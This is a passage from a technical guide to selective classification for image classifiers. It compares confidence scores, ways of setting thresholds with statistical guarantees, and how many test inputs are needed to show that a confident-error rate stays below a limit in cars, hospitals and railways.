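This was a sensible first comparison, but it can't settle which score to use now. The images were small, two of the datasets were easy, and differences on the digits often amounted to only a few predictions. Learned confidence ran on VGG16, where it worked considerably better than on the six-layer network used for the other methods, so its second place may partly reflect the network. Evidential learning is missing from the traffic sign results because it did not perform reasonably well on them with either network, which is a warning for anyone planning to use it on more than a few classes.

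The methods also used very different amounts of computation. Dropout used 100 passes, the ensemble used seven, and the others used one. Henne and colleagues did not report run times. An ensemble is usually more accurate than its members, so its lower RER comes partly from making fewer errors and partly from ranking them better. The higher accuracy is useful, but a single larger network might provide it too.

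### Larger comparisons

Jaeger and colleagues tested many more scores on six image datasets, with test images both like and unlike the training images. They concluded that no method from the literature beat the softmax baselines across a realistic range of conditions. The table gives some of their results for convolutional networks on images like those in training. Each value is the area under the risk-coverage curve multiplied by 1,000, and lower is better.

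| Dataset | Maximum softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Learned confidence | ConfidNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wildlife cameras | 62.3 | 52.6 | 95.8 | 143 |
| Web photographs, broad classes | 8.19 | 7.79 | 9.71 | 8.30 |
| Tissue slides | 10.1 | 6.93 | 33.8 | 5.04 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 70.2 | 67.0 | 91.3 | 72.7 |
| Photographs, 10 classes | 5.62 | 5.23 | 5.22 | 5.32 |
| House numbers | 4.85 | 4.75 | 7.27 | 4.81 |

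Learned confidence beat softmax only on the ten-class photograph dataset, where it had come second in 2020. On tissue slides, its area was more than three times as large as softmax's, so choosing it for a medical classifier because of the 2020 benchmark would have been a mistake. ConfidNet was the best of the four on tissue slides and by far the worst on wildlife, so its ranking on one dataset is a poor guide to its ranking on another.

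The headline result from Jaeger and colleagues needs careful reading because they count the softmax score averaged over dropout samples as a softmax baseline. This averaged score beat the ordinary softmax score on all six datasets in the table, but it required 50 passes through the network. With a vision transformer, it was better on five datasets and clearly worse on the wildlife dataset. They did not test deep ensembles or evidential learning, so their study neither confirms nor contradicts the 2020 result that ranked ensembles first.

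Later work has reached similar conclusions about most of the alternatives. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) reviews careful evaluations in which elaborate scores rarely detected failures better than single-pass ones. It also cites a benchmark on medical images under distribution shift in which no score was best in every setting.

### Large pretrained vision models

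Many developers now start from a large model that someone else has trained on millions of images. Retraining it several times for an ensemble may be too expensive, so confidence scores that work on a finished model are more attractive.

Shin and Kim explain how an unusual image can get the same maximum softmax score as a typical one. Just before its last layer, a common vision transformer describes each image with 768 numbers, called features. The score reduces these to a single number, so around any given image, the features can change slightly in 767 of the 768 independent directions with almost no effect on the score.

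Their method, CANARY, measures how typical the features are for the predicted class:

1. Remove the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and keep the remainder.
2. Measure the distance from this remainder to the 100th nearest one among correctly classified training images of the predicted class.
3. Convert the distance and the softmax score into percentiles, using correctly classified validation images.
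4. Combine the two in a weighted sum of logarithms, with a weight chosen on validation data.

The first step matters because the main directions mostly separate the classes, and the softmax score already reflects that separation. Measuring distance from the predicted class instead of from all training images improved the distance score by 5.6 percentage points when Shin and Kim used that score alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they combined it with softmax.

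CANARY matched or beat softmax in 382 of 385 combinations of network and shifted test set, and the three losses were tiny. Most of the gain came on natural changes in the images. CANARY gained little where softmax already ranked errors well. For two versions of the same network, the improvement was 0.42 percentage points for the one with the poorer softmax ranking and 0.08 for the other. The method needs no retraining and only one forward pass, but it has to store and search features. Storing 768 32-bit numbers for each of about 1.28 million training images would take almost 4 gigabytes, which is a lot for a car's computer.

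Adding a distance can also make a confidence score worse. In *ShiftGuard*, adding a feature distance to a combination of softmax and entropy raised the area under the risk-coverage curve from 0.0086 to 0.0136, which is about 59% worse. This result comes from a single run on ten classes. CANARY is partly protected against this because its validation step can give the distance a very small weight if it doesn't help.

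Trying several single-pass scores is worthwhile for models that match images to text, although it makes little difference for a ten-class network. CLIP, a widely used model of this kind, can sort images into classes without task-specific training by comparing each image with the class names. *To Trust Or Not To Trust Your Vision-Language Model's Prediction* (2025) reports that on pet photographs, entropy ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one 89% of the time, compared with 77% for maximum concept matching, a softmax score designed for such models. On aircraft, both did so about 73% of the time.

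When a classifier is inaccurate, its confidence score usually also does poorly at separating errors from correct predictions. *ViLU* (2025) tested CLIP on 13 datasets and found that the quality of one such score, maximum concept matching, closely followed CLIP's accuracy. On satellite images, where CLIP was right 36% of the time, the score ranked correct predictions above wrong ones in 64% of comparisons, not far above the 50% expected by chance. Detectors that learned from data did better. When accuracy is this low, improving the classifier is probably the first thing to try.

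### Why real classifiers fall short of the ideal

An ideal score, like classifier D's in the calibration example, puts every correct prediction above every wrong one. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, show that the distance from this ideal is at most the sum of five terms:

- **Ambiguity in the data.** Some inputs don't determine the answer, such as a sign too blurred to read.
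- **A model that is too weak.** The network gets inputs wrong that a better one would get right.
- **Poor ranking.** The score puts some wrong predictions above correct ones.
- **Limited test data.** The measured curve differs from the true one by chance.
- **Imperfect training and distribution shift.** Training stops short of the best solution, or conditions change afterwards.

A better confidence score directly reduces only the ranking term. In experiments, more capable networks came closer to the ideal, and noisier labels moved them further away. But the terms influence one another. A more capable network often ranks its predictions better too, so a developer can't always tell which term an improvement came from.

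Rabanser and Papernot also suggest that developers look for ranking error by training a second model to predict the classifier's mistakes. If this model predicts them better than the existing confidence score does, the ranking can be improved. Otherwise, the score may be near its limit, provided that the second model was powerful enough and had enough mistakes to learn from.

Some of the apparent gap comes from wrong labels. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, ran 66 classifiers on ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which are web photographs that people had since relabelled. All 66 were marked wrong on 1,892 images, and 61% of those with a clear new label had a wrong original label, compared with 11.1% of all images. An ensemble is least able to catch mistakes that all its members make, so a developer who sees many of them should check the labels before blaming the score. The share of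 wrong labels among such mistakes could be very different for traffic signs or X-rays.

### When rescaling changes which errors pass

Recalibrating the scores after training can't change the curve of RAR against RER as long as the predictions stay in the same order of confidence. If the scores fall and the threshold stays at 0.95, fewer errors pass the threshold, but so do fewer correct predictions. The developer could get the same result by raising the threshold on the old scores.

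Temperature scaling, the most common method, divides all logits by a number $T$ before the softmax. With two classes it never changes the order. With three or more it can, as these two predictions show:

| | Logits | Score at $T = 1$ | Score at $T = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction X | 2, 0, −8 | 0.881 | 0.727 |
| Prediction Y | 3, 0, 0 | 0.909 | 0.691 |

A higher temperature gives more weight to the classes the model did not predict. Y has two strong competing classes and X has only one, so Y's score falls further and X ends up with the higher score. If the system accepts only one of the two, it accepts Y before scaling and X afterwards. If X is the wrong one, scaling has added a confident error.

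Such swaps tend to have little effect overall. Rabanser and Papernot tried temperature scaling on three networks that classify photographs into 100 classes. It consistently improved calibration but left the distance from the ideal largely unchanged. Ensembles of five networks reduced that distance the most, because averaging can move a prediction a long way up or down the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues recommend temperature scaling as another way to stop high scores from rounding to 1.

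Some recalibration methods make the ranking worse. Histogram binning replaces all scores within a range with one value. If every score from 0.90 to 1.00 becomes 0.97, no threshold can separate those predictions, and the system must accept all of them or none. Isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never decreases to the scores, can create similar ties where the curve is flat. Vector scaling adjusts each class's logit separately, so it can reorder predictions and even change the predicted class. Rabanser and Papernot cite earlier work in which binning and vector scaling consistently made it harder to separate errors from correct predictions, and advise against using either for this purpose.

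### Choosing under a limit on computing time

| Score | Forward passes | What the system stores | Work before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax or entropy | 1 | One network | None |
| Learned confidence | 1 | One network | Retrain with a second output |
| Evidential learning | 1 | One network | Retrain with a new output and loss |
| Feature distance with softmax | 1, plus a search | One network and training features | Choose a weight on validation data |
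| Separate detector | 1, plus the detector | One network and a detector | Collect mistakes and train the detector |
| Ensemble of five | 5 | Five networks | Train five networks |
| Monte Carlo dropout, 20 samples | Up to 20 | One network | None if it already has dropout |

The developer should start with maximum softmax and entropy at 64-bit precision and plot RAR against RER on held-out data. If a threshold meets both limits with some margin, the developer does not need a more complicated score. Comparing other scores with this result also shows whether they are worth the added complexity.

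If softmax isn't good enough and time allows, an ensemble of five networks is the best next step. Suppose a car's camera delivers ten images a second, which leaves 100 milliseconds per image, and one pass through a network takes 12 milliseconds. Five networks running one after another take 60 milliseconds. Seven take 84, which may leave too little time for planning and braking. Twenty dropout samples would take 240 milliseconds, which is too long. The developer should also test a single larger network that takes 60 milliseconds, since it might reduce errors just as much. A clinic that can wait several seconds for each X-ray can use any of these methods.

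If there is time for only one pass through the network, a feature distance combined with softmax is worth trying on a large pretrained model, and a detector that corrects the softmax score is worth trying if the classifier makes enough mistakes to train the detector. Dropout mainly suits a network that already contains dropout layers and that the developer can't retrain. The case for learned confidence and evidential learning is weaker, because results for learned confidence vary widely between datasets and evidential learning failed on the traffic signs in 2020. Either would have to beat softmax on the developer's own data before being used, and that comparison should also count the dangerous confusions separately.

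The final comparison has to run at the same numerical precision as the product. Chips in vehicles often use fewer bits to save time and energy. For the vision transformer on photographs in ten classes, Jaeger and colleagues found that the softmax score ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one 95% of the time at 64 bits and 69% at 16 bits.

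## Setting the threshold and proving that the rate is met

After choosing a confidence score, a developer must pick a threshold and show, from a limited number of labelled inputs, that the remaining error rate (RER) stays below its limit. Showing this requires new data, because errors above the threshold look rarer than they are on the inputs used to pick it.

### Chow's rule

The classic way to set a threshold weighs the cost of an error against the cost of declining. Chow's rule, named after Chao K. Chow's early work on character recognition, accepts a prediction only if acting on it is cheaper on average than using the fallback. If $p$ is the probability that the prediction is right, $E$ the cost of an error and $D$ the cost of declining, acting costs $(1-p)E$ on average, so the system should act when

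$$p > 1 - \frac{D}{E}.$$

Chow's rule minimises total cost and puts no fixed limit on the RER. Suppose that in the earlier X-ray example a radiologist's reading costs €10 and a missed critical finding costs €20,000. The threshold is then 1 − 10/20,000, or 0.9995. Each signed-off X-ray has less than a 0.05% chance of being an error, and if the classifier signs off 20% of all X-rays, the RER is below 0.01%, which happens to be the hospital's limit. But if a shortage of radiologists raised the cost of a reading to €40, the threshold would fall to 0.998, and the same number of signed-off X-rays could contain four times as many errors.

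*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) gives a version of the rule in which the cost of declining can vary between inputs. Slowing down does less harm on an empty side street than on a busy motorway, so the threshold should be higher on the side street.

The rule only requires the system to determine whether a prediction's probability of being correct is above the threshold. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), declining costs a fifth as much as an error, so the threshold is 0.8, and probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. But a softmax score may not show which side of the threshold the probability is on. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) points out that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact class probabilities, which nobody has in practice. If a classifier is right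 on only 99% of the X-rays it scores at 0.9995, signing one off costs €200 on average, while a radiologist would have read it for €10.

The costs can be as uncertain as the probabilities. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, gave the example of assigning a cost to disengaging a car's autopilot. They preferred to start from a permitted error rate and look for the threshold that meets it.

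### Why a tuned threshold looks better than it is

A developer who starts from a permitted rate will usually want the lowest threshold that meets it, because that leaves the fewest cases for the fallback. Suppose the limit is an RER of 0.1% and the developer has 10,000 labelled inputs, which allows 10 confident errors. The developer ranks the inputs by confidence score, from highest to lowest, and sets the threshold just above the score of the eleventh error. The measured RER is then exactly 0.1%.

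The true RER is probably higher. The position of the eleventh error varies by chance from sample to sample. Averaged over many samples, the true RER at a threshold chosen this way is 11/10,001, or 0.11%, and it exceeds the limit in about 58% of samples.

The bias is most obvious if the developer sets the threshold just above the confidence of the most confident error. The measured RER is then zero, however bad the classifier is. Trying several networks and scores on the same data and keeping the best one makes the bias worse, because each attempt is another chance to get a low RER by luck.

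The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold on one set of inputs and test it on another. If labels are too scarce for that, the developer can use one set for both, provided that the calculation accounts for the threshold having been chosen on the same inputs.

### Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm

Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm, called selection with guaranteed risk (SGR), looks for the lowest threshold that keeps selective risk below a target. The developer supplies a trained classifier, a confidence score, $m$ labelled inputs that the classifier has not trained on, a target risk $r^*$ and a permitted chance $\delta$ that the guarantee fails. The algorithm then works as follows:

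1. Sort the inputs by confidence score.
2. Set the threshold to the score of the input in the middle of the list, and count the accepted predictions and the errors among them.
3. Calculate an upper bound on the true selective risk at that threshold.
4. If the bound is below $r^*$, try a lower threshold, halfway down the rest of the list. Otherwise, try a higher one, halfway up.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the search has tried $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ thresholds, and return the last threshold together with its bound.

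With $n$ accepted predictions and $k$ errors among them, the bound in step 3 is the value of $b$ that solves

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}\,b^{j}(1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{\lceil \log_2 m\rceil}.$$

The left side is the probability of seeing $k$ or fewer errors if the true risk is $b$. A risk higher than $b$ would make so few errors even less likely, so the developer can rule it out. Statisticians call $b$ the Clopper–Pearson bound, and no valid bound based only on the number of errors is tighter.

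Dividing $\delta$ by $\lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ accounts for the search trying several thresholds. With 5,000 inputs the search tries 13 thresholds, and if each bound fails with a probability of at most $\delta/13$, the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. Trying more thresholds makes each bound wider. For a target of 1% and a $\delta$ of 0.001, a threshold with no errors needs 943 accepted predictions if the search tries 13 thresholds, and 1,535 if it tries all 5,000.

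The guarantee bounds selective risk with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the labelled inputs, assuming that these inputs and those met in use are drawn independently from the same distribution. The same bound applies to RER, which can never exceed selective risk. The developer has to check the bound that the algorithm returns, because it can be well above the target if the score ranks errors badly.

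Geifman and El-Yaniv tried the algorithm on image networks with a $\delta$ of 0.001, using half of each validation set for the search and half to check the result. The last column of the table is their coverage multiplied by their selective risk.

| Images | Target risk | Coverage on the second half | Selective risk on the second half | RER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 0.72% |
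| Photographs, 10 classes | 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 1.26% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 2% | 21.3% | 1.87% | 0.40% |
| Web photographs, 1,000 classes | 2% | 25.9% | 1.64% | 0.42% |

The selective risk stayed below the target every time, but the bounds that Geifman and El-Yaniv published don't seem to follow from their formula. In the first row, the search accepted 3,911 of 5,000 images, with about 31 errors. The formula gives a bound of about 1.5% for these counts, but the published bound is 0.99%. To get a bound below 1%, the accepted images could have included only about 17 errors, which would have required a higher threshold and reduced coverage. A developer should therefore recalculate the bound and not expect 78% coverage at a guaranteed 1% risk from a similar network.

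The proof also has a gap. The binomial bound is valid for a threshold fixed before anyone looks at the labels, but the search picks each threshold based on the errors it has just counted, and the published proof sketch doesn't account for this. *SIFT* (2026), a paper on checking the reasoning of language models, avoids the problem by fixing a list of $K$ candidate thresholds in advance and testing each at $\delta/K$. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which identifies molecules from mass spectra, still uses the original search.

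### PAC confidence predictions

*PAC Confidence Predictions for Deep Neural Network Classifiers* applies the same kind of binomial calculation to ranges of scores (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"). The method sorts labelled inputs into $K$ bins by confidence score, counts the correct predictions in each, and calculates a Clopper–Pearson interval for each bin's true accuracy, allowing each interval an error probability of $\delta/K$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of the labelled inputs, all $K$ intervals contain the true accuracy of their bins. As with SGR, this guarantee holds only if the inputs in use come from the same distribution as the labelled inputs.

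The guarantee applies to the average accuracy in a bin. If the accuracy interval for scores between 0.95 and 1 runs from 98.9% to 99.4%, the classifier may still be wrong on blurred images in that bin far more than 1.1% of the time. To calculate an upper bound on RER, the developer would multiply the highest plausible error rate in each accepted bin by the share of inputs in that bin, add the results, and allow for uncertainty in those shares.

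One experiment shows why the bounds are better than point estimates. A fast network classified web photographs when it was confident and passed the rest to a slower, more accurate network, much as a classifier passes cases to a fallback. The slow network had an error rate of 22.32%, and the limit for the combination was two percentage points higher, at 24.32%. Setting the threshold from the measured accuracy of each bin gave a combined error rate of 24.54%, which exceeded the limit. Using the bounds reduced it to 23.26% but made classification slower, because more images went to the slow network.

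In the paper's other application, a simulated robot stops if a network predicts that the robot could not brake safely after its next move. The method bounds the share of journeys that would become unsafe without the network and the share of unsafe moments that the network misses. It allots half of $\delta$ to each bound and multiplies the two bounds. The robot met its safety target but reached its destination less often, mainly because its driving software alone was safe in only about 30% of journeys.

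### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee in return for a lower threshold. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that the average loss on a new input stays at or below a chosen level $\alpha$ if the developer slightly inflates the measured loss before comparing it with $\alpha$. For confident errors, the rule is to take the lowest threshold $t$ at which

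$$\frac{n_{CI}(t) + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha,$$

where $n_{CI}(t)$ is the number of confident errors among $n$ labelled inputs. In effect, the developer assumes that the next input will be a confident error too.

The proof requires the labelled inputs and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The proof also requires that the loss never rise as the threshold rises, which is true when the loss counts confident errors.

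The guarantee is an average over both the labelled inputs and the new one, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states explicitly. It does not promise that the RER of a particular classifier, with the threshold from one particular dataset, is below $\alpha$. The difference is large. For a limit of 0.1% and 10,000 labelled inputs, a developer who puts the threshold just above the first error that the rule does not permit gets the following results:

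| Rule | Confident errors permitted | Chance that the true RER exceeds 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| The measured RER is at most 0.1% | 10 | 58% |
| Conformal risk control | 9 | 46% |
| Upper bound at the 95% level | 4 | 3% |

Angelopoulos and colleagues found the same effect in an experiment with images of the gut. They set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a network misses, and repeated the procedure on 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share was 9.87%, which met the limit as intended, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. If the results followed a bell curve, about 45% of the splits exceeded the limit, although part of the variation between splits comes from the limited number of test images.

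An average guarantee may suit a company that sets thresholds for hundreds of products, but an assessor who has to accept or reject one classifier needs a high-probability guarantee.

Selective risk doesn't satisfy the second assumption, because it can rise with the threshold, and Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the method can then fail by any amount. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, offers a replacement with a correction term. If $K$ is the largest number of places that the threshold moves on the sorted list when the developer leaves out one input, the correction is

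$$\frac{2\max(\alpha,\,1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[K]}{n+1}.$$

With $\alpha$ at 1%, 10,000 inputs and an average $K$ of 5, the correction is 0.1 percentage points. Angelopoulos expects $K$ to be small for scores that rank errors reasonably well, and the developer can estimate it by resampling the data. But the correction applies to a loss averaged over all inputs, so the developer has to divide it by coverage to bound selective risk. The published formula omits that step. At 20% coverage the correction is 0.5 points, and the guaranteed selective risk is 1.5% on average, not 1.1%. Limiting RER is simpler because it needs no correction.

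### How many test inputs the proof takes

Once the threshold is fixed, the proof is a matter of counting. If the true RER were $r$, the chance of seeing no confident error in $n$ independent inputs would be $(1-r)^n$. To rule out rates of $r$ or more at the 95% level, that chance must be at most 5%, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-r)} \approx \frac{3}{r}.$$

Showing an RER of at most 0.1% therefore takes 2,995 inputs without a confident error, and showing 0.01% takes 29,956.

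A test that permits no errors is the shortest, but a good classifier will often fail it. The table gives the test sizes for an RER limit of 0.1% and the chance that a classifier with a true RER of 0.05% would pass.

| Confident errors permitted | Independent inputs needed | Chance of passing at a true RER of 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 22% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 31% |
| 5 | about 10,510 | 57% |
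| 10 | about 16,960 | 77% |

The developer has to choose a row before the test starts. Suppose the developer plans for 2,995 inputs, finds one confident error, and extends the test to 4,740 in the hope of finding no more. A classifier with a true RER of exactly 0.1% then has two chances to pass, so its probability of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Only accepted predictions count toward selective risk. Showing a selective risk of at most 0.1% takes 2,995 accepted predictions, or about 5,990 inputs at 50% coverage. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on checking scientific claims, makes the general point that estimates of selective risk become unstable at very low coverage. If a classifier accepts 500 of 10,000 inputs and gets them all right, the test shows only that its selective risk is below 0.6%.

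In the earlier hospital example, if the classifier signs off no critical finding during the test, the hospital needs 29,956 X-rays to show that it meets the limit of 0.01% of all X-rays, and 598 critical X-rays to show that it meets the limit of 0.5% of critical X-rays. If 2% of all X-rays are critical, the hospital has to collect about 29,900 X-rays to get 598 critical ones, so one test of 30,000 X-rays could cover both limits.

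Testing several thresholds on the same inputs requires more inputs. With 20 candidate thresholds, the simple correction tests each at a level of 0.05/20, or 0.25%, which raises the number of inputs needed for a limit of 0.1% from 2,995 to about 5,990. The developer can avoid the correction by fixing the list of thresholds in advance, testing them from the highest down, and stopping at the first one that fails. The chance of wrongly approving any threshold is then still at most 5%, because the procedure would first have to wrongly pass the highest threshold whose true rate is over the limit. This works well for RER, but for selective risk the highest threshold may accept too few inputs to pass, which would end the procedure at once.

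The choice of formula also affects the test size. *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification* simulated 200 inputs with a true error rate of 10%. The average upper bound at the 95% level was 14.3% with the exact binomial calculation, 15.6% with a newer method based on betting, and 18.7% with Hoeffding's inequality, a simple formula that many papers use. The gap is much larger when errors are rare. If a test finds no errors, Hoeffding's inequality needs about 1.5 million inputs to show that the error rate is at most 0.1%, 500 times as many as the exact calculation.

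The normal approximation has the opposite fault. If the sample contains no errors, it gives an upper bound of zero on the error rate, whether the sample has ten inputs or ten million. *SIFT* notes that bounds of this kind are valid only as the sample becomes very large.

### Video frames and other related inputs

Two minutes of video at 30 frames a second cannot show that a classifier's RER is below 0.1%, even though it contains more than 2,995 frames, because the classifier tends to be right or wrong on successive frames together.

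Suppose a test has 3,000 frames, 100 from each of 30 encounters with pedestrians, and the classifier makes no confident errors. If the classifier always gets the frames of an encounter either all right or all wrong, the test contains only 30 independent inputs, and the RER could be as high as 9.5%. If errors within an encounter are only partly correlated, the upper bound is between 0.1% and 9.5%, and the developer would have to measure the correlation to find it.

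If the developer counts each encounter as one input instead, the test requires much more driving. In the earlier stop-sign example, showing that the car misses at most one sign in 2,000 takes 5,990 signs without a miss, or about 30,000 miles. The signs also need to be different, since passing the same sign every morning mostly repeats one test. In medicine, several X-rays of the same patient also mostly repeat one test, so a test should count patients or use one image from each.

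### The floor set by wrong labels

A test cannot show an error rate much lower than the error rate of its labels. Suppose a classifier is perfect and certain about every input, but 0.1% of the labels are wrong. A test of 2,995 inputs would contain about three apparent confident errors on average, and if the test allowed none, the classifier would have only a 5% chance of passing.

Rechecking the label of every apparent error removes this problem but misses the mistakes that the network and the label share. These are especially likely if the same annotators labelled the training data. To show at the 95% level that shared mistakes affect at most 0.1% of the inputs, an expert would have to recheck 2,995 randomly chosen confident predictions that matched their labels and find no mistake. This check cannot establish a rate lower than the expert's error rate. For a limit of 0.01%, the hospital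 would need a more reliable source of truth than a second reading, such as a CT scan or the patient's later medical history.

Some vehicle labels are uncertain for a different reason. If a safety monitor makes a car brake and no collision follows, the recording does not show whether one would have occurred without the braking. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that engineers have to simulate what the car would have done without the intervention, and that the answer depends on the simulation. Their statistical analysis assumes the labels are correct.

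### Prior belief and failure-free operation

Salako and Muhammad, of City St George's, University of London, ask how much an assessor can conclude from failure-free operation if the assessor already had good reason to trust the software. Their example is a monitor that either allows a car's planned movement or intervenes. It can fail by intervening unnecessarily or by allowing a dangerous movement. Only the second failure leaves the fallback unused, so only that one would count towards an RER limit.

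Bayesian methods combine a prior belief with test results. Because a full prior is hard to justify, the assessor in this paper states only a few beliefs, such as being 90% sure that the probability of failure is at most $1.09 \times 10^{-10}$. The method, called conservative Bayesian inference, then considers every prior that fits those beliefs and reports the lowest confidence that any of them gives.

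Under their formula, an assessor with that 90% belief needs 747 failure-free inputs to be 95% confident that the failure probability is at most 0.1%, compared with 2,995 under the ordinary test. An assessor who was initially 50% sure would need 2,943, so the reduction comes almost entirely from the strength of the prior belief. An assessor would need remarkable evidence to be 90% sure that a perception network fails less than once in nine billion inputs.

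In one scenario, the monitor handles about $9 \times 10^{11}$ inputs without failing and then fails once. To return to 95% confidence, it must handle about $10^{13}$ more without another failure. This assumes the assessor can rule out probabilities below some tiny minimum for each type of failure separately. If the assessor can set a minimum only for the two types combined, confidence drops to zero and no amount of further success restores it.

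The drop to zero follows from how the method picks the worst prior. The assessor's beliefs allow for the possibility that the monitor is very reliable and never intervenes needlessly. The worst prior puts all of the assessor's trust in that possibility. A single needless intervention rules it out and leaves only the unreliable alternatives.

One error has a far smaller effect on the ordinary binomial test, raising the number of inputs required from 2,995 to about 4,740. Salako and Muhammad also describe a log of 50,000 inputs with two failures of each type. The binomial test would put the failure probability below about 0.018%, while their method, with only a combined minimum, gives no confidence. No assessor has to hold the worst prior, and Salako and Muhammad call their reliability targets illustrative. A log should still record the type of every failure, because in the scenario with one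 failure, an assessor who did not know its type would have asked for about a thousandth as much further evidence.

They also consider an assessor who thinks that test results may not be independent, so that one result may influence the next. This assessor's confidence rises with the first failure-free inputs, then peaks and eventually falls towards zero. A very long run without failure starts to look like a long spell of easy conditions, which an unreliable monitor would also pass.

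### The comparison with railways

Railway engineers face the same problem with stricter targets. They use safety integrity levels (SIL) from 1 to 4, with 4 the strictest. Braband and Schäbe argue in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that a learned classifier's errors should count toward the rate of random dangerous failures a system is allowed. Ordinary software gets no part of that allowance, because engineers are supposed to remove its faults during development.

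Braband and Schäbe, who work for the manufacturer Siemens Mobility and the inspection company TÜV Rheinland, considered relying on past operation alone. This would take 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, where the 3 is the same factor as in $3/r$. A fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night would need 34 years to reach 300 million hours. Braband and Schäbe conclude that assessors have to analyse the model itself.

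Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, attempt this for a network that detects obstacles in front of driverless freight trains. They analyse the network's layers mathematically to divide all possible images into groups, then use those groups in statistical tests to estimate the residual error probability with an upper confidence limit. They argue that testing on a purely random sample cannot show that the whole network has been covered, because it ignores the network's internal structure. Their residual error probability includes dangerous classification errors at any confidence score, so it is closer to an ordinary error rate for one class than to RER.

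Peleska and colleagues then lower the risk through redundancy. Three detection modules, each with two channels, must all agree, and the train falls back to a safe state if they don't. With this design, they calculate a hazard rate below $10^{-7}$ per hour using cameras alone. The figure holds only for speeds up to 120 km/h, because they found no reliable published failure probabilities for faster trains.

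Redundancy can also reduce the amount of testing needed, as Werling and colleagues show for a car that brakes when at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times, respectively. If they fail independently, the estimated probability that the car doesn't brake is $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole car would take about 100,000 successful stops. Both estimates are averages over the possible values of the true probability. Showing with 95% confidence that the probability is no higher than $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ would take about 272,000 successful stops.

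The railway and car calculations both assume that the channels fail independently, and a test of this size can't confirm that they do. If dense fog blinded all three of the car's sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the car would fail to brake about ten times as often as estimated, but there is a 90% chance that 1,000 test encounters would include no such fog.

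## Where confident errors survive testing

A classifier can pass its acceptance test and still exceed its limit on the remaining error rate (RER) in use. The test bounds only the average RER over inputs like those tested. Errors can therefore come from kinds of input that the test lacked, or from a small group of inputs whose errors barely change the average.

A very small number of unusual inputs can use up the safety margin. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the true RER on familiar inputs is 0.05%. If one input in 1,000 is of a new kind that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence half the time, the total rises to 0.1%. Developers have trouble collecting such inputs in advance, because training data cover only a small part of what can happen and rare conditions tend to be under-represented, as *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) points out.

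### Inputs unlike the training data

Many image networks can become more confident as an input moves away from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLU), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. The argument has four steps:

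1. For any given input, some units are active and the rest output zero. While that pattern stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so each logit is a linear function of the input, $z_k = v_k \cdot x + a_k$.
2. The number of patterns is finite, so they divide the space of all possible inputs into a finite number of regions. Each region is convex, which means that a straight line can't leave it and come back.
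3. Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it outwards along a straight line. It can't return to a region it has left, so it eventually stays in one region for good.
4. In that last region, $z_k = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$. The gap between the largest logit and every other one grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and the softmax score approaches 1.

For example, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give a score of 0.665. If the offsets $a_k$ are zero, multiplying the input by 5 raises the score to 0.993, and multiplying it by 10 raises it to 0.99995. The proof assumes that no two classes have the same $v_k$ in the last region, which is almost certainly true of any normally trained network. Temperature scaling doesn't prevent the rise, because dividing the logits by a constant only means that the input must be multiplied by a larger number to reach the same score.

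The proof does not apply directly to images, because it multiplies inputs without limit and pixel values have a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore also tested networks on real images of unfamiliar things. The table shows results for a network that sorts photographs into ten classes. The last two columns use the threshold at which the network accepts 95% of its own test images.

| Images | Mean score, standard training | Mean score, noise training | Accepted, standard training | Accepted, noise training |
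|---|---|---|---|---|
| The network's own test images | 0.949 | 0.948 | 95% | 95% |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.263 | 78.3% | 11.8% |
| Photographs from 100 other classes | 0.764 | 0.764 | 71.5% | 71.1% |
| Classrooms | 0.738 | 0.745 | 66.7% | 67.7% |

None of these unfamiliar images belongs to any of the ten classes, so every one the network accepts is a confident error. If house numbers made up 1% of all inputs, they would add 0.78 percentage points to the standard network's RER.

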